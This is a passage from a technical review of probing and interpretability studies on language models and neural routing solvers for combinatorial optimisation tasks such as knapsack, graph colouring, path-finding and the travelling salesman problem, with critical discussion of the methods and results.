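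Larger models were better at stating computed features. Each doubling of the parameter count raised the share of answers within 1% of the truth by 3 to 8 percentage points. However, the trend is based on only five models, and both gpt-oss models reason before they answer, so reasoning may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

The same mixture affects the study's results on "null" replies. On the hardest features, their share rose by about 7 percentage points per doubling, but with *p*-values of 0.38 and 0.39 the trend could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect which family the larger models came from, since the Llama models nearly always gave a number and the gpt-oss models often did not.

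To test written reasoning, the researchers asked the Llama models to write two to four sentences of explanation before giving the number. This made the 3-billion-parameter model consistently worse, improved the 8-billion-parameter model on only some features, and helped the 70-billion-parameter model a little on the standard format. It also took 1.27 to 1.87 times as long.

This is a weak test of what reasoning can do, because the token limits were too low for a model to copy out a thousand weights and add them up. The Llama models had 512 tokens for the explanation and the answer, and gpt-oss had 1,024 for its reasoning. Some of the smallest model's failures came directly from the limit, because it used up its tokens on the explanation and never produced a number.

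Da Ros and colleagues distinguish that failure from two others. The gpt-oss models tended to return "null" when they could not compute a value, so the user can at least see that something went wrong. The Llama models tended to give a wrong number in the right format, which a downstream program would accept without raising an error. A blank from the 3-billion-parameter model looks the same as one from gpt-oss, but it only means that the model ran out of room.

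Asking a language model for these features has little practical value when a conventional program is available. A few lines of code compute them in microseconds to milliseconds, while the models took roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long and were often wrong.

### Why a readable value may not reach the answer

Several groups have used counting tasks, where the right answer is easy to check, to compare a model's answers with what can be decoded from its internal representations. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a typical question is how many cats a passage mentions. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.997, but the model wrote the correct number 7.2% of the time.

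Garcia's explanation is geometric. The model scores each possible next token *k* by multiplying its last hidden state *h* with a stored vector *u_k*, so moving the state a distance δ along a direction *ŵ* changes the score by

$$\delta\, u_k^{\top}\hat w=\delta\,\lVert u_k\rVert\cos\theta_k ,$$

where θ_k is the angle between the two directions. For the direction that encodes the count and the vectors for the digits, the cosine was at most 0.032 in size. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the digit scores hardly respond to the count.

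Retraining only the nine digit vectors raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, which supports this account. But accuracy was 0% with the same retraining when the model could write freely. Small changes to the attention weights raised free-writing accuracy to 83.1%, so some of the problem lies earlier in the network. The probes also read the average state of the tokens that mention a cat, whereas the model answers from the last token of the prompt, so the count may be readable from the cat tokens but never reach the last token.

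*RepProbe* (2026) avoids that difficulty in a test of models that count repeated actions in video. Its probe reads the same state from which the model produces its answer, and both the probe and the model's output step are linear, so when the probe succeeds, the count must have been available in a form that the output step could have used. On clips with many repetitions, the probe's average error was 2.75 for one model, compared with 6.35 for the model's own answers, and 3.54 for another, compared with 13.43.

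The asking and decoding tests on optimisation problems do not support the same inference. The probes read hidden states from a run in which the model had seen no question, so nothing in the prompt indicated which feature to compute. The model answered questions in separate runs, with different hidden states. The comparison shows that a trained predictor can get closer to a feature's value than the model's answer does, but not that the model had the value and failed to report it.

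A model may not use a value in its answer even when a probe can decode that value from the right run and position. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had six open-weight models count identical items and fitted a linear probe to the last token of the prompt. Shifting the hidden state along the direction the probe found left the answer unchanged at almost every layer in every model. But when they replaced the last token's whole final-layer state with one from another prompt, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer. The state therefore contained the answer, but not in the part the probe read.

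The same experiments suggest that probing only the final layer, as Da Ros and colleagues did, can miss information held in earlier layers. Rounded to a whole number, the early-layer readout matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, and this share fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. When sequences were too long for the models to count, the early readout still rose with the true count, while the last-layer readout fell. The loss was slight for Garcia's short passages, with an *R*² of 0.992 at the last layer. If a final-layer probe fails to find a feature, the model may still have represented it in an earlier layer.

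*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) defines the gap as a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same causal questions. It sets a stricter condition for a hidden state to *encode* an answer, requiring the probe to give the opposite answer when the evidence in the question is reversed and control probes to stay at chance. A comparable test for a knapsack instance would be to double the largest weight and check that the decoded maximum also doubles.

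### Choosing a solver from hidden states

The third test is *algorithm selection*, which means choosing the solver that will do best on a given instance. Solvers have different strengths, so the one with the best average performance can be a bad choice for a particular instance. John Rice formalised the task in 1976 as a mapping from instance features to algorithms, and regarded choosing good features as one of its most important and least clear parts.

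*Instance space analysis* places instances on a low-dimensional map according to their features and marks the regions where each algorithm does well. Da Ros and colleagues took their instances, solvers, performance data and expert-designed features from earlier studies of this kind. The data covered twelve solvers for job-shop scheduling, three for knapsack, and two each for packing and colouring.

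For graph colouring, one solver is DSATUR, which next colours the node whose neighbours already use the most different colours. The other is MAXIS, which works with large groups of unconnected nodes that can share a colour. Often both need the same number of colours, so the researchers scored choices with *set-aware accuracy*, which counts a choice as correct if it is among the best solvers for that instance. An invented example shows the effect of ties:

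| Graph | Colours with DSATUR | Colours with MAXIS | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | DSATUR |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | either |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | either |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | MAXIS |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | DSATUR |

A policy that always chooses DSATUR is correct on four out of five graphs. If the researcher had recorded both ties as wins for MAXIS alone, the same policy would have scored two out of five, although its colourings would be no worse. Set-aware accuracy, which accepts any tied winner, is the fairer measure, but ties raise the score of every policy, including those that ignore the instance.

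The researchers trained classifiers on the hidden states and, for comparison, on the expert-designed features. With boosted trees as the classifier, the accuracies were as follows:

| Problem | Expert features | Hidden states | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 0.866 | 0.907 | +0.041 | 0.001 |
| Graph colouring | 0.903 | 0.918 | +0.014 | 0.153 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.982 | 0.991 | +0.009 | 0.246 |
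| Knapsack | 0.611 | 0.586 | −0.025 | 0.358 |

Hidden states predicted slightly better than expert-designed features on bin packing, and the differences on the other three problems could be due to chance. Da Ros and colleagues conclude that the two predict about equally well.

Other researchers have also tried to avoid expert features, usually by training a network to replace them. In *Transformer-Based Feature Learning for Algorithm Selection in Combinatorial Optimisation*, Pellegrino, Akgün and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to learn features from formal descriptions of instances. If general-purpose models already provide useful features, researchers do not need to train a network for each new problem.

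### How much the parity is worth

Two sets of features can reach the same accuracy because both are good or because neither adds much. To tell these cases apart, we can compare them with a baseline that ignores the instance and always picks the solver that won most often in the training data. The baseline's accuracy averaged about 0.79 over the four problems. Boosted trees, the best classifier, scored 0.041 higher, making about a fifth fewer mistakes. Logistic regression scored 0.014 higher, and a neural network scored below the baseline. The 0.041 is an average over all the inputs tested, of which 45 were hidden states and two were conventional features, so it mostly reflects the hidden states.

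The results on individual problems are no stronger. With twelve solvers to choose from, an accuracy of 0.98 or 0.99 on job-shop scheduling suggests that one solver wins or ties on almost every instance, which leaves little room for better features to improve accuracy. Knapsack leaves the most room for improvement, and the hidden states did worse there. Their lead on bin packing is about 18 of 440 instances, their deficit on knapsack is about 7 of 265, and their lead on job-shop scheduling is 2 of 223. These samples are too small to establish that the two sets of features are equally good.

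The first version of the study gives a better idea of how useful the hidden states can be. In that version, a classifier that ignored the instance scored 0.699, while boosted trees trained on hidden states scored 0.891, which removes almost two thirds of the mistakes. Expert features scored 0.899, and a formal test found the two sets of features equivalent to within 0.01. The two versions are not strictly comparable, since even the simplest classifier scores differently in each, but part of the drop in the revised version is probably due to its smaller sample, which left a job-shop classifier fewer than 180 instances to learn from.

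So hidden states carry information about which solver will do well, but it is unclear what kind. The study has no control with an untrained copy of a model, and none with a classifier that works from simple statistics of the text, such as its length or the frequency of certain digits. Without these controls, the accuracy could come from properties of the input that any network would pass on.

The results give some reason to suspect this. The 3-billion-parameter model did as well as the 120-billion one at choosing a solver, and the choice of model had no significant effect (*p* = 0.17), although the same models differed greatly when asked to compute an average. The text format made no significant difference either, even though only the standard and natural-language versions of a knapsack instance name its class, such as "AlmostStronglyCorrelated", which is an obvious clue. The code-like version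 leaves the name out. Hidden states from all three formats did about equally well, so the class names are not the main source of the accuracy.

Szeider (2026), in *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings*, ran the missing text control on a related method. Szeider used Google's embedding model, a network that represents a text as a single vector, to embed raw problem files, and chose the solver that had done best on the most similar files. The main benchmark had 1,367 satisfiability instances (3-SAT is the special case with short conditions) and 31 solvers to choose from.

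Szeider scored a method by its average running time, counting ten times the time limit whenever the chosen solver failed to finish. Two reference points give the score a scale. The *single best solver* is the one with the best average, and the *virtual best solver* is an imaginary one that always picks correctly. With *S* and *V* for their scores and *X* for the method's, the share of the possible gain that the method achieves is

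$$\frac{S-X}{S-V}.$$

On this benchmark *S* is 3,066 and *V* is 271. Counting short character sequences in the first 10,000 characters of each file gave a score of 1,527, or 55% of the possible gain. The pretrained embedding model scored 1,217 on the same text, or 66%, and a classifier using expert features scored 956, or 75%. Szeider concludes that the pretrained model captures more than surface statistics because it did better than character counts. But character counts, which don't represent how the conditions interact, achieved most of the same gain.

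Szeider's other experiments show how much such comparisons depend on the method used with the features. The embeddings beat a standard classifier with expert features on nine of eleven benchmarks, but when Szeider used the same similarity-based method for both, the expert features beat the embeddings on eight. Varying the length of the text from 5,000 to 30,000 characters made no systematic difference, which Szeider takes as a sign that the method relies on coarse statistics of the instance.

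Near-identical instances can also make a selector look better than it is. On the satisfiability benchmark, the score became 33% worse when the closest files were not given more weight, but only 2% worse once Szeider had removed the duplicate files. The collections that Da Ros and colleagues used also contain generated families of similar instances. If the training data included instances from the same family as a test instance, a classifier could recognise the family and choose the solver that had won on it.

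### A statistical signal without the computation

Da Ros and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing an *encoded statistical signal* from an *executable computation*. A signal is a regularity that links the hidden states to a feature, so that a probe can estimate the feature's value. A computation is a procedure that takes the instance and returns the exact value. They argue that small and large models encode the signal in their hidden states to a similar degree, but do not reliably carry out the computation.

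When asked in natural language for the numbers of nodes and edges stated in a graph problem, all five models copied them exactly. Linear probes on the same models were off by 17 to 26 on average because they estimated the numbers from a summary of the whole text. The probes estimated the harder features in the same way, and their estimates were more accurate than the model's own answer only when the model could not do the calculation.

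For the same reason, the researchers do not interpret the gap between asking the model and decoding its hidden states as evidence for or against understanding. They suggest that it could reflect partial understanding, a statistical association, or a limit in how the model turns its states into an answer, and they leave it to studies of mechanism to decide among these. Their caution is justified because none of their tests intervenes on a hidden state to see whether the model uses what the probe finds.

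The probed features also limit what the study can show about solving. Node counts, average weights and longest durations describe an instance, and the study did not probe for any part of a solution, such as which items belong in the best knapsack or how early a schedule could end. Solver choice is more closely related to solving because it depends on how an algorithm will behave, but a rough description of the instance may be enough to predict it. Researchers have so far probed for parts of a solution, such as the links of the best tour, mainly in networks built for routing.

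## Pretrained models on graphs and paths

Path-finding is well suited to studying a model's internals because textbook algorithms solve it in a known order of steps, and researchers can check whether the model's layers follow that order. The graph is also new to a general language model, so any information about it in the hidden states must come from the prompt.

### Looking for a textbook search

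Breadth-first search and depth-first search can both solve a star graph. Breadth-first search follows all branches outwards together, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses either algorithm. They gave the model a prompt describing rooms that form a tree two steps deep, starting from a lobby, and asked whether a path led to a goal room. The model had to answer yes or no.

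They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of the search. Suppose the lobby leads to rooms A and B, A leads to C and D, and B leads to E and F. Successive layers should then link pairs of rooms in one of these orders:

| Step | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby–A | lobby–A |
| 2 | lobby–B | A–C |
| 3 | A–C | A–D |
| 4 | A–D | lobby–B |
| 5 | B–E | B–E |
| 6 | B–F | B–F |

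To read a sequence of steps from the hidden states, the researchers took the two rooms with the most similar states at each layer as that layer's step. They compared this sequence with every order in which breadth-first search (BFS) or depth-first search (DFS) could explore the tree. Matching steps had to come in the right order but not in neighbouring layers. Even with this lenient rule, the average share of matching steps was only 0.18 for BFS and 0.24 for DFS. The similarities between rooms also changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no sign of separate steps.

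The attention weights gave a more positive result. The last token, from which the model answers, attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to those on the wrong path in 14 of 32 layers, and significantly less in three. Attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13 and 14, and the last token's attention shifted to the correct response around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model gradually moves its attention towards the right path without searching exhaustively or building a full map. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly and matched neither algorithm.

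The experiment does not rule out breadth-first search. A model could follow both branches at once by linking several pairs of rooms in the same layer, but the test kept only one pair per layer. The tree is also as shallow as the two-node star graphs that Xu and colleagues excluded, so a model could find the right branch with one lookup back from the goal. Such a model would match neither column of the table.

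The attention shift is therefore modest evidence that the model computes which branch is right. It doesn't show what procedure the model runs or whether these states determine the answer, because the researchers observed the states without changing them. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable search procedures from small transformers trained only on graphs, so the negative result doesn't mean that transformers can't search.

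### Attention heads that group edges

Before a model can search a graph, it has to connect edges that are scattered through the text. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, found heads that seem to help connect the edges. In some middle layers of Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, the tokens of an edge attend to earlier edges that start from the same node. If the prompt lists (0,1) (0,3) (2,3), the tokens of (0,3) attend to (0,1), while (2,3) starts a new group because its first node is different. On a chart of the attention weights, these groups form a sawtooth pattern.

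Liu and colleagues infer that the models spontaneously reconstruct the graph. They argue that the *attention sink*, the tendency of language models to give a large share of their attention to the first token, obscures this structure.

The pattern groups edges by source node, which shows at most that the model represents part of the input. The researchers had sorted the edges that way, so edges with the same source were next to each other, and a head that attends to nearby text could produce a similar pattern. The grouping also doesn't trace paths. Edges (0,3) and (3,5) together lead from 0 to 5, but they fall into different groups because their source nodes differ.

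To test whether the sink does harm, Liu and colleagues reduced the first token's attention weight α₀ to γα₀, with γ between 0 and 1, and shared the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

$$\alpha'_j=\alpha_j\left(1+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0}\right).$$

If the first token had 80% of the attention and γ were 0.5, its share would fall to 40% and every other weight would triple. The change in accuracy varied greatly between tasks:

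| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | With the change | Qwen3-8B | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cycle? | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.395 | 0.905 |
| Are two nodes connected? | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.537 | 0.858 |
| Shortest path | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The change greatly improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It also helped when the edges were unsorted, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the heads respond to structure and not just to layout. But the formula boosts every token except the first, including those from unrelated edges. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles was 0.395 when the researchers changed all the heads in those layers, but 0.143 when they changed only the heads that showed the pattern. The gains therefore can't be credited to edge grouping. None of the five general-purpose models got more than 4% of shortest paths right, with or without the change.

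### Graphs learned from a random walk

A model can also infer a graph that the prompt does not explicitly describe. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the words visited by a random walk, which moves to a neighbouring word at each step, and the model had to continue the walk. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigned to neighbours of the current word.

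For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 26 over its recent appearances. They then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most, known as the first two *principal components*. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this without relying on a picture, they used the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

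where *h*ᵢ is the average state of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar states. As the walk grew longer, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

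They also considered whether the model might just copy a word's neighbours from earlier in the text. A perfect copier succeeds as soon as the current word has appeared before. If words come up at random, the chance of this after *l* words from a graph of *n* nodes is

$$p=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l},$$

or about 87% after 100 words on a 50-word ring. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, which did not fit this curve. That rules out perfect copying, but a copier that works unreliably at first could also lag behind the curve.

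Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains the results. An *induction circuit* combines two kinds of attention head. *Previous-token heads* copy information about the preceding token into each token's hidden state. *Induction heads* use this information to find what followed earlier appearances of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This is always a valid step in a random walk, so the model does not need a representation of the whole grid to predict valid steps.

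Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero. Zeroing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and zeroing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30. Zeroing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid shape remained without the induction heads, so the shape alone isn't enough for good predictions. Zeroing the previous-token heads destroyed the shape.

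To explain the shape, Arditi gave each word a random vector *e*ᵢ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j,$$

where *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of word *i*. This one step was enough to make the grid appear in the plot. A ring shows why. The cosines between long random vectors are close to zero, but after the mixing step, neighbours on a large ring have a cosine of about 0.67, words two steps apart about 0.17, and words further apart still about zero. Each vector has mixed only with its neighbours, yet the overlaps link up into the whole ring. In the model, previous-token heads would do this mixing, because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour.

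Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform a vector before adding it, and that the account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk even though previous-token heads work from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gives a mathematical theory of how the shape arises.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs, a grid and a ring, to try to distinguish copying from an internal model of the whole graph. When the two graphs shared the same 16 words and contributed equally to the prompt, both shapes appeared in the hidden states, along different directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend. However, principal components are at right angles by construction, and the natural check would be to apply Arditi's mixing step to both graphs at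 once. The energy measure also doesn't support their argument, because it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 with a longer walk, and a lower value means a closer fit to the graph.

They then used activation patching. Each pair of prompts, one walk on the grid and one on the ring, ended on the same word. The researchers measured how much higher the model scored that word's grid neighbours than its ring neighbours, a difference they call Δ. They copied the last token's state from the grid run into the ring run and calculated how much of the gap this closed:

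$$E_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}}-\Delta_{\text{ring}}}.$$

| Layer (of 32) | Share of the gap closed | Score advantage for grid links absent from the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The patch made the model favour grid links that were absent from the ring prompt, which the researchers take as evidence against pure copying. But the copied state came from a 1,400-token run that included the grid, and that walk would have crossed nearly every link many times. Copying within that run could have put the links into the state. The near-total effect at layer 30 is also unsurprising for a patch so late in the network.

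The steering result is harder to explain as copying one pair of words. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged hidden states over 1,000 contexts for each graph and added the difference between the averages to new ring runs. At the strongest setting, this closed 0.449 of the gap, compared with 0.019 for a random direction of the same length and −0.006 for a direction built from shuffled labels. Steering hardly helped with specific links that the context had not shown. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work side by side.

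Even if the model represents the graph, it may not be able to use that representation for anything except continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation *inert* if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response, and *deployable* if it plays one. The four open models they tested usually chose a valid next word when they continued a walk directly. The models struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although their hidden states fit the graph equally well in both cases.

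In a second test, the models saw a walk followed by example pairs that obeyed a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so applying the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

The random-walk studies support the claim that hidden states describe the instance. But the text contains every link, and the patched state controls only the next step, which the model can choose by remembering one neighbour. None of these experiments required the model to find a route to a goal.

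### Probing the graph of a proof

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for a graph that the model would have to work out. In a *DAG*, or directed acyclic graph, the edges are arrows, and following them never leads back to the starting node. In their graphs, the nodes are the statements of a proof, and an arrow leads from each premise to the conclusion it supports.

One example contains the fact "Fiona is cold" and the rules that cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. The question is whether Fiona is nice. The researchers define a statement's depth by its longest route to the final conclusion:

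$$\text{depth}(v)=\max_u d(u,s)-d(v,s),$$

where *s* is the final conclusion and *d* counts the arrows on the longest route. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "green" 1, "young" 2, "smart" 3, "red" 4 and "nice" 5. The shortest route would put "green" only one step from the end, because it supports "nice" directly, but the proof can't use that step until it has established "red".

The researchers gave the model the facts and rules followed by one statement at a time, without the proof, and averaged the hidden states of the statement's tokens into a vector *z*. They trained three *structural probes*, which recover relations between items. The depth probe is a weighted sum of the entries of *z*, trained to score the deeper of two statements higher. The distance probe predicts the number of arrows between two statements from |*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ|, the size of the difference in each entry. The adjacency probe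 uses the same differences to predict whether an arrow connects the two statements.

All three probes did best around layer 25 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, where they scored well above three baselines. One baseline kept only the statement and removed the facts and rules, another used only the words of the text, and the third shuffled the labels, which brought the scores close to chance. A purely lexical explanation is therefore unlikely. However, the statement-only baseline can't detect one cue in the full prompt, where only premises repeat a listed fact word for word.

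The three probes are also less independent than they appear. In the test set, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart in depth had a direct arrow between them, but only 1,173 of the 11,878 pairs further apart did. Guessing an arrow whenever two statements were one level apart, using only their depths, would give an F1 score of about 0.86. (F1 combines the share of guessed arrows that are right with the share of real arrows found.) A good adjacency score may therefore add little to a good depth score.

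Zhong and colleagues also tried to show that the model uses this structure. While Qwen3-4B was writing out its reasoning, they changed the hidden states of the statements it mentioned so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct proof. In three runs on each of 121 questions the model had originally got wrong, correct answers rose from 47 of 363 to 63 after one intervention and 73 after three. The interventions had almost no effect on questions it had originally got right.

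This is suggestive, but the baseline was no intervention rather than random changes of the same size. The changes were also calculated from the correct proof, so they may have given the model hints about the answer. The probes are fair evidence that hidden states hold quantities the model had to compute, because finding a statement's place in the proof requires combining several rules. It is still unclear whether the model uses those quantities to prove the conclusion.

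### Looking ahead and keeping alternatives

A solver that plans a route must hold information about steps it hasn't yet written, and perhaps about other routes it could take. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measures both, using path-finding tasks, artificial grammars and ordinary text. Hidden states contain too much detail to directly measure how much information they share with later text, so the paper trains a vector-quantised autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into codes from a fixed list, and calculates the mutual information from the codes.

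They found that hidden states carry information further ahead on some tasks than on others, so no single number describes a model's planning horizon. The states also kept information about correct continuations that the model did not use. Next-token predictions relied most on recent computations, but earlier parts of the text remained informative.

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues offers a simple explanation for the path-finding result. A hidden state that preserves the graph carries information about every route through it, whether or not the model has compared them. Compression makes this explanation less likely, because a short code can't hold a whole graph and should keep only what is prominent in the state. The result fits a model that has worked out several routes, but mutual information can't show whether the model chose between them. Testing that would require an intervention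 that removes one route from the hidden states and leaves the others in place.

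## Specialised routing and scheduling networks

Unlike language models, the networks in this section take in coordinates, loads or machine times as numbers instead of text, and most learn only one kind of problem. They are relevant here because researchers can probe them for parts of the optimal solution as well as for properties of the instance.

### Building a tour one city at a time

Zhang and colleagues probed AM (2019), POMO (2020) and LEHD (2023), three transformers that solve the travelling salesman problem. Each first turns a city's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. Attention layers then pass information between all the cities, whereas a token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens.

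To choose the next city, the network scores each unvisited city and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The most probable city is added to the tour, the surrounding software removes it from the candidates, and the process repeats until none are left.

AM and POMO do most of their computation before the tour starts. An encoder with three layers (AM) or six (POMO) processes all the cities once, and a single light attention step then uses the resulting fixed vectors to choose each move. LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder") has one encoder layer and six decoder layers, and reruns the decoder before every move on the start city, the current city and the unvisited cities.

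AM and POMO use reinforcement learning, in which the network builds tours and training makes the shorter ones more likely. LEHD uses supervised learning, in which the network copies the next city from solved examples. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) tested all three on maps of 100 random cities, always taking the most probable next city. AM's tours were 4.35% longer than the shortest, POMO's 0.85% and LEHD's 0.57%.

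### Distances and tempting short links

Zhang and colleagues' first probe predicts the distance between the current city and one unvisited city from the two cities' vectors. A linear probe on the input vectors should fail. Moving a city east increases its distance from a city to its west but reduces its distance from a city to its east, so no fixed weight on the east–west coordinate works in both cases.

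The second probe distinguishes links in the best tour from short links outside it. In the four-town example, B is the nearest town to A, but the best tour goes from A to C, so A–C is a positive example and A–B a negative one. The researchers collected one such pair from each of 10,000 random maps, using an exact solver to find the best tour. They then solved each map again with the short link forced in, and again with the correct link forbidden. The tour got longer both times, which confirmed that no equally short tour would reverse the labels.

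The table gives the results for 20 cities. "With products" means the probe could also use the two vectors multiplied entry by entry.

| Probe input | Distance (*R*²) | With products | Best link or short link (AUROC) | With products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors (AM) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, last layer | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, last layer | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
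| LEHD, last layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A linear probe can read distance directly from LEHD's hidden states, but for AM and POMO it mostly needs the products. LEHD's score is high only for distances from the current city, and *R*² was 0.09 for distances between two unvisited cities. The last layer therefore holds the distances relevant to the next move and little about the rest of the map.

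The second probe is the stronger test because membership of the best tour depends on all the cities, while a distance depends on only two. A network must therefore combine information from across the map to represent membership. Much of the distance can be recovered from products of the input vectors, but the input vectors don't help predict membership, with or without these products.

The two signals also change differently with depth, with distances present early and the information that separates the two kinds of link building up later. On 100 cities, the distance score of the probe with products fell from 0.99 after POMO's first layer to 0.90 after its sixth, while the AUROC for the best link rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Across LEHD's six decoder layers, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.85, with a slight dip near the end.

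However, a probe could score well on this test without any information about the best tour, because every negative example is a link to the nearest available city and every positive example is a link to one further away. The probe would only need to recognise the nearest city and reject it. A classifier that saw only the length of the link reached an AUROC of 0.64, which suggests that distance does give away some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues call that score close to guessing, but a classifier that also knew how crowded the neighbourhood was could probably do better. Adding cases where the nearest city is the right choice would settle the matter, since a probe that always rejects the nearest city would fail on them.

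### Load limits and job order

The capacitated vehicle routing problem adds delivery constraints. Each customer has a demand, each vehicle has a load limit, and every route starts and ends at a depot. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a probe could recover the sum of two customers' demands. It did so perfectly from the input vectors, because the demands are part of the input. By the last layer, the *R*² of a probe given only the products of the two customers' vectors had fallen to 0.35 for AM on 20 customers and 0.13 for POMO on 100.

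AM and POMO choose the next customer by a product-like comparison, so this drop suggests that information about demand is hard to use when choosing. The researchers infer that these networks rely on *masking*, in which software sets the probability of every forbidden customer to zero. The linear probe on the two full vectors still scored 0.87 or more, so the vectors did contain information about demand.

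*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) tested masking more directly by training the same network designs in two ways. One group could choose only customers that met every constraint. In the other, software ruled out only customers already visited, and training penalised the network for breaking other constraints. Afifi then searched for small changes to an instance, such as a larger vehicle, that would make a forbidden customer allowed. The search found such changes only for the networks trained with penalties, even when Afifi supplied the masked networks with forbidden customers to consider. This supports the suspicion that training gives a network little pressure to represent a rule that software already enforces. The networks trained with penalties produced solutions about 2.8% to 2.9% worse than the best known, compared with 1.4% to 1.8% for the fully masked networks.

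Another probe predicted whether two customers share a route in a near-optimal solution, which is again part of the answer. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 on AM and LEHD for 20 customers, compared with 0.50 on AM's input vectors. Afifi found AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in other networks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AM scored highest on this probe but was not the best solver, so the score does not measure how well a network uses the information.

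For job-shop scheduling, the researchers probed a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph. The probe reached an AUROC of 1 at distinguishing pairs of operations in their required order from pairs in the wrong order, and 0.5 with deliberately wrong labels. But the problem already specifies the order of operations within a job, so the result shows that the network preserves the input. A test comparable to the one on tour links would have the probe predict which of two jobs should use a shared machine first, such as the short cut before the long one in the earlier example.

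### Reading the probe's weights

Zhang and colleagues introduced *coefficient significance probing* to identify which entries of the hidden state carry the information a probe uses. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show this. The method measures the size of each weight in the trained probe and tests whether it differs significantly from zero. The probe reads two vectors of 128 entries, so it has 256 weights. About 13 of these would pass a 5% test by chance, and the researchers corrected for this.

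In LEHD, the probe for the best link put its largest weights on entries 31 and 97 of the candidate city's vector, on both 20 and 100 cities. The researchers then edited LEHD's last hidden state on maps of 100 cities:

| Edit | Excess tour length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only entries 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only entries 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only entries 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Delete 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
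| Delete 31 | 0.90% |
| Delete 97 | 1.80% |
| Delete 98 and 126 | 0.62% |

This shows that the network's choices depend on entries the probe identified, which decoding alone would not show. Two entries were also enough on 1,000 cities, where the excess rose only from 3.17% to 3.56%. The table also shows redundancy like that Jiang found in small sequence networks. Deleting either entry alone does little harm, and entry 32 can substitute for entry 31.

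LEHD scores each candidate city with a single weighted sum of its last hidden state, so the choice needs only one number per city by then. This makes it less surprising that two numbers are enough. The experiment locates the finished answer, which earlier layers computed.

Zhang and colleagues also link these weights to generalisation. LEHD, which copes best with larger maps, kept the same top two entries when the number of cities rose from 20 to 100. In AM and POMO the top entries mostly changed, although several stayed the same when the number rose only to 21. This is a correlation across only three networks. Based on it, the researchers retrained LEHD with a penalty that favoured using few entries. The mildest penalty reduced the excess on 1,000 cities from 3.17% to 2.87%, but the strongest raised the excess on a standard collection of benchmark maps from 5.26% to 8.61%.

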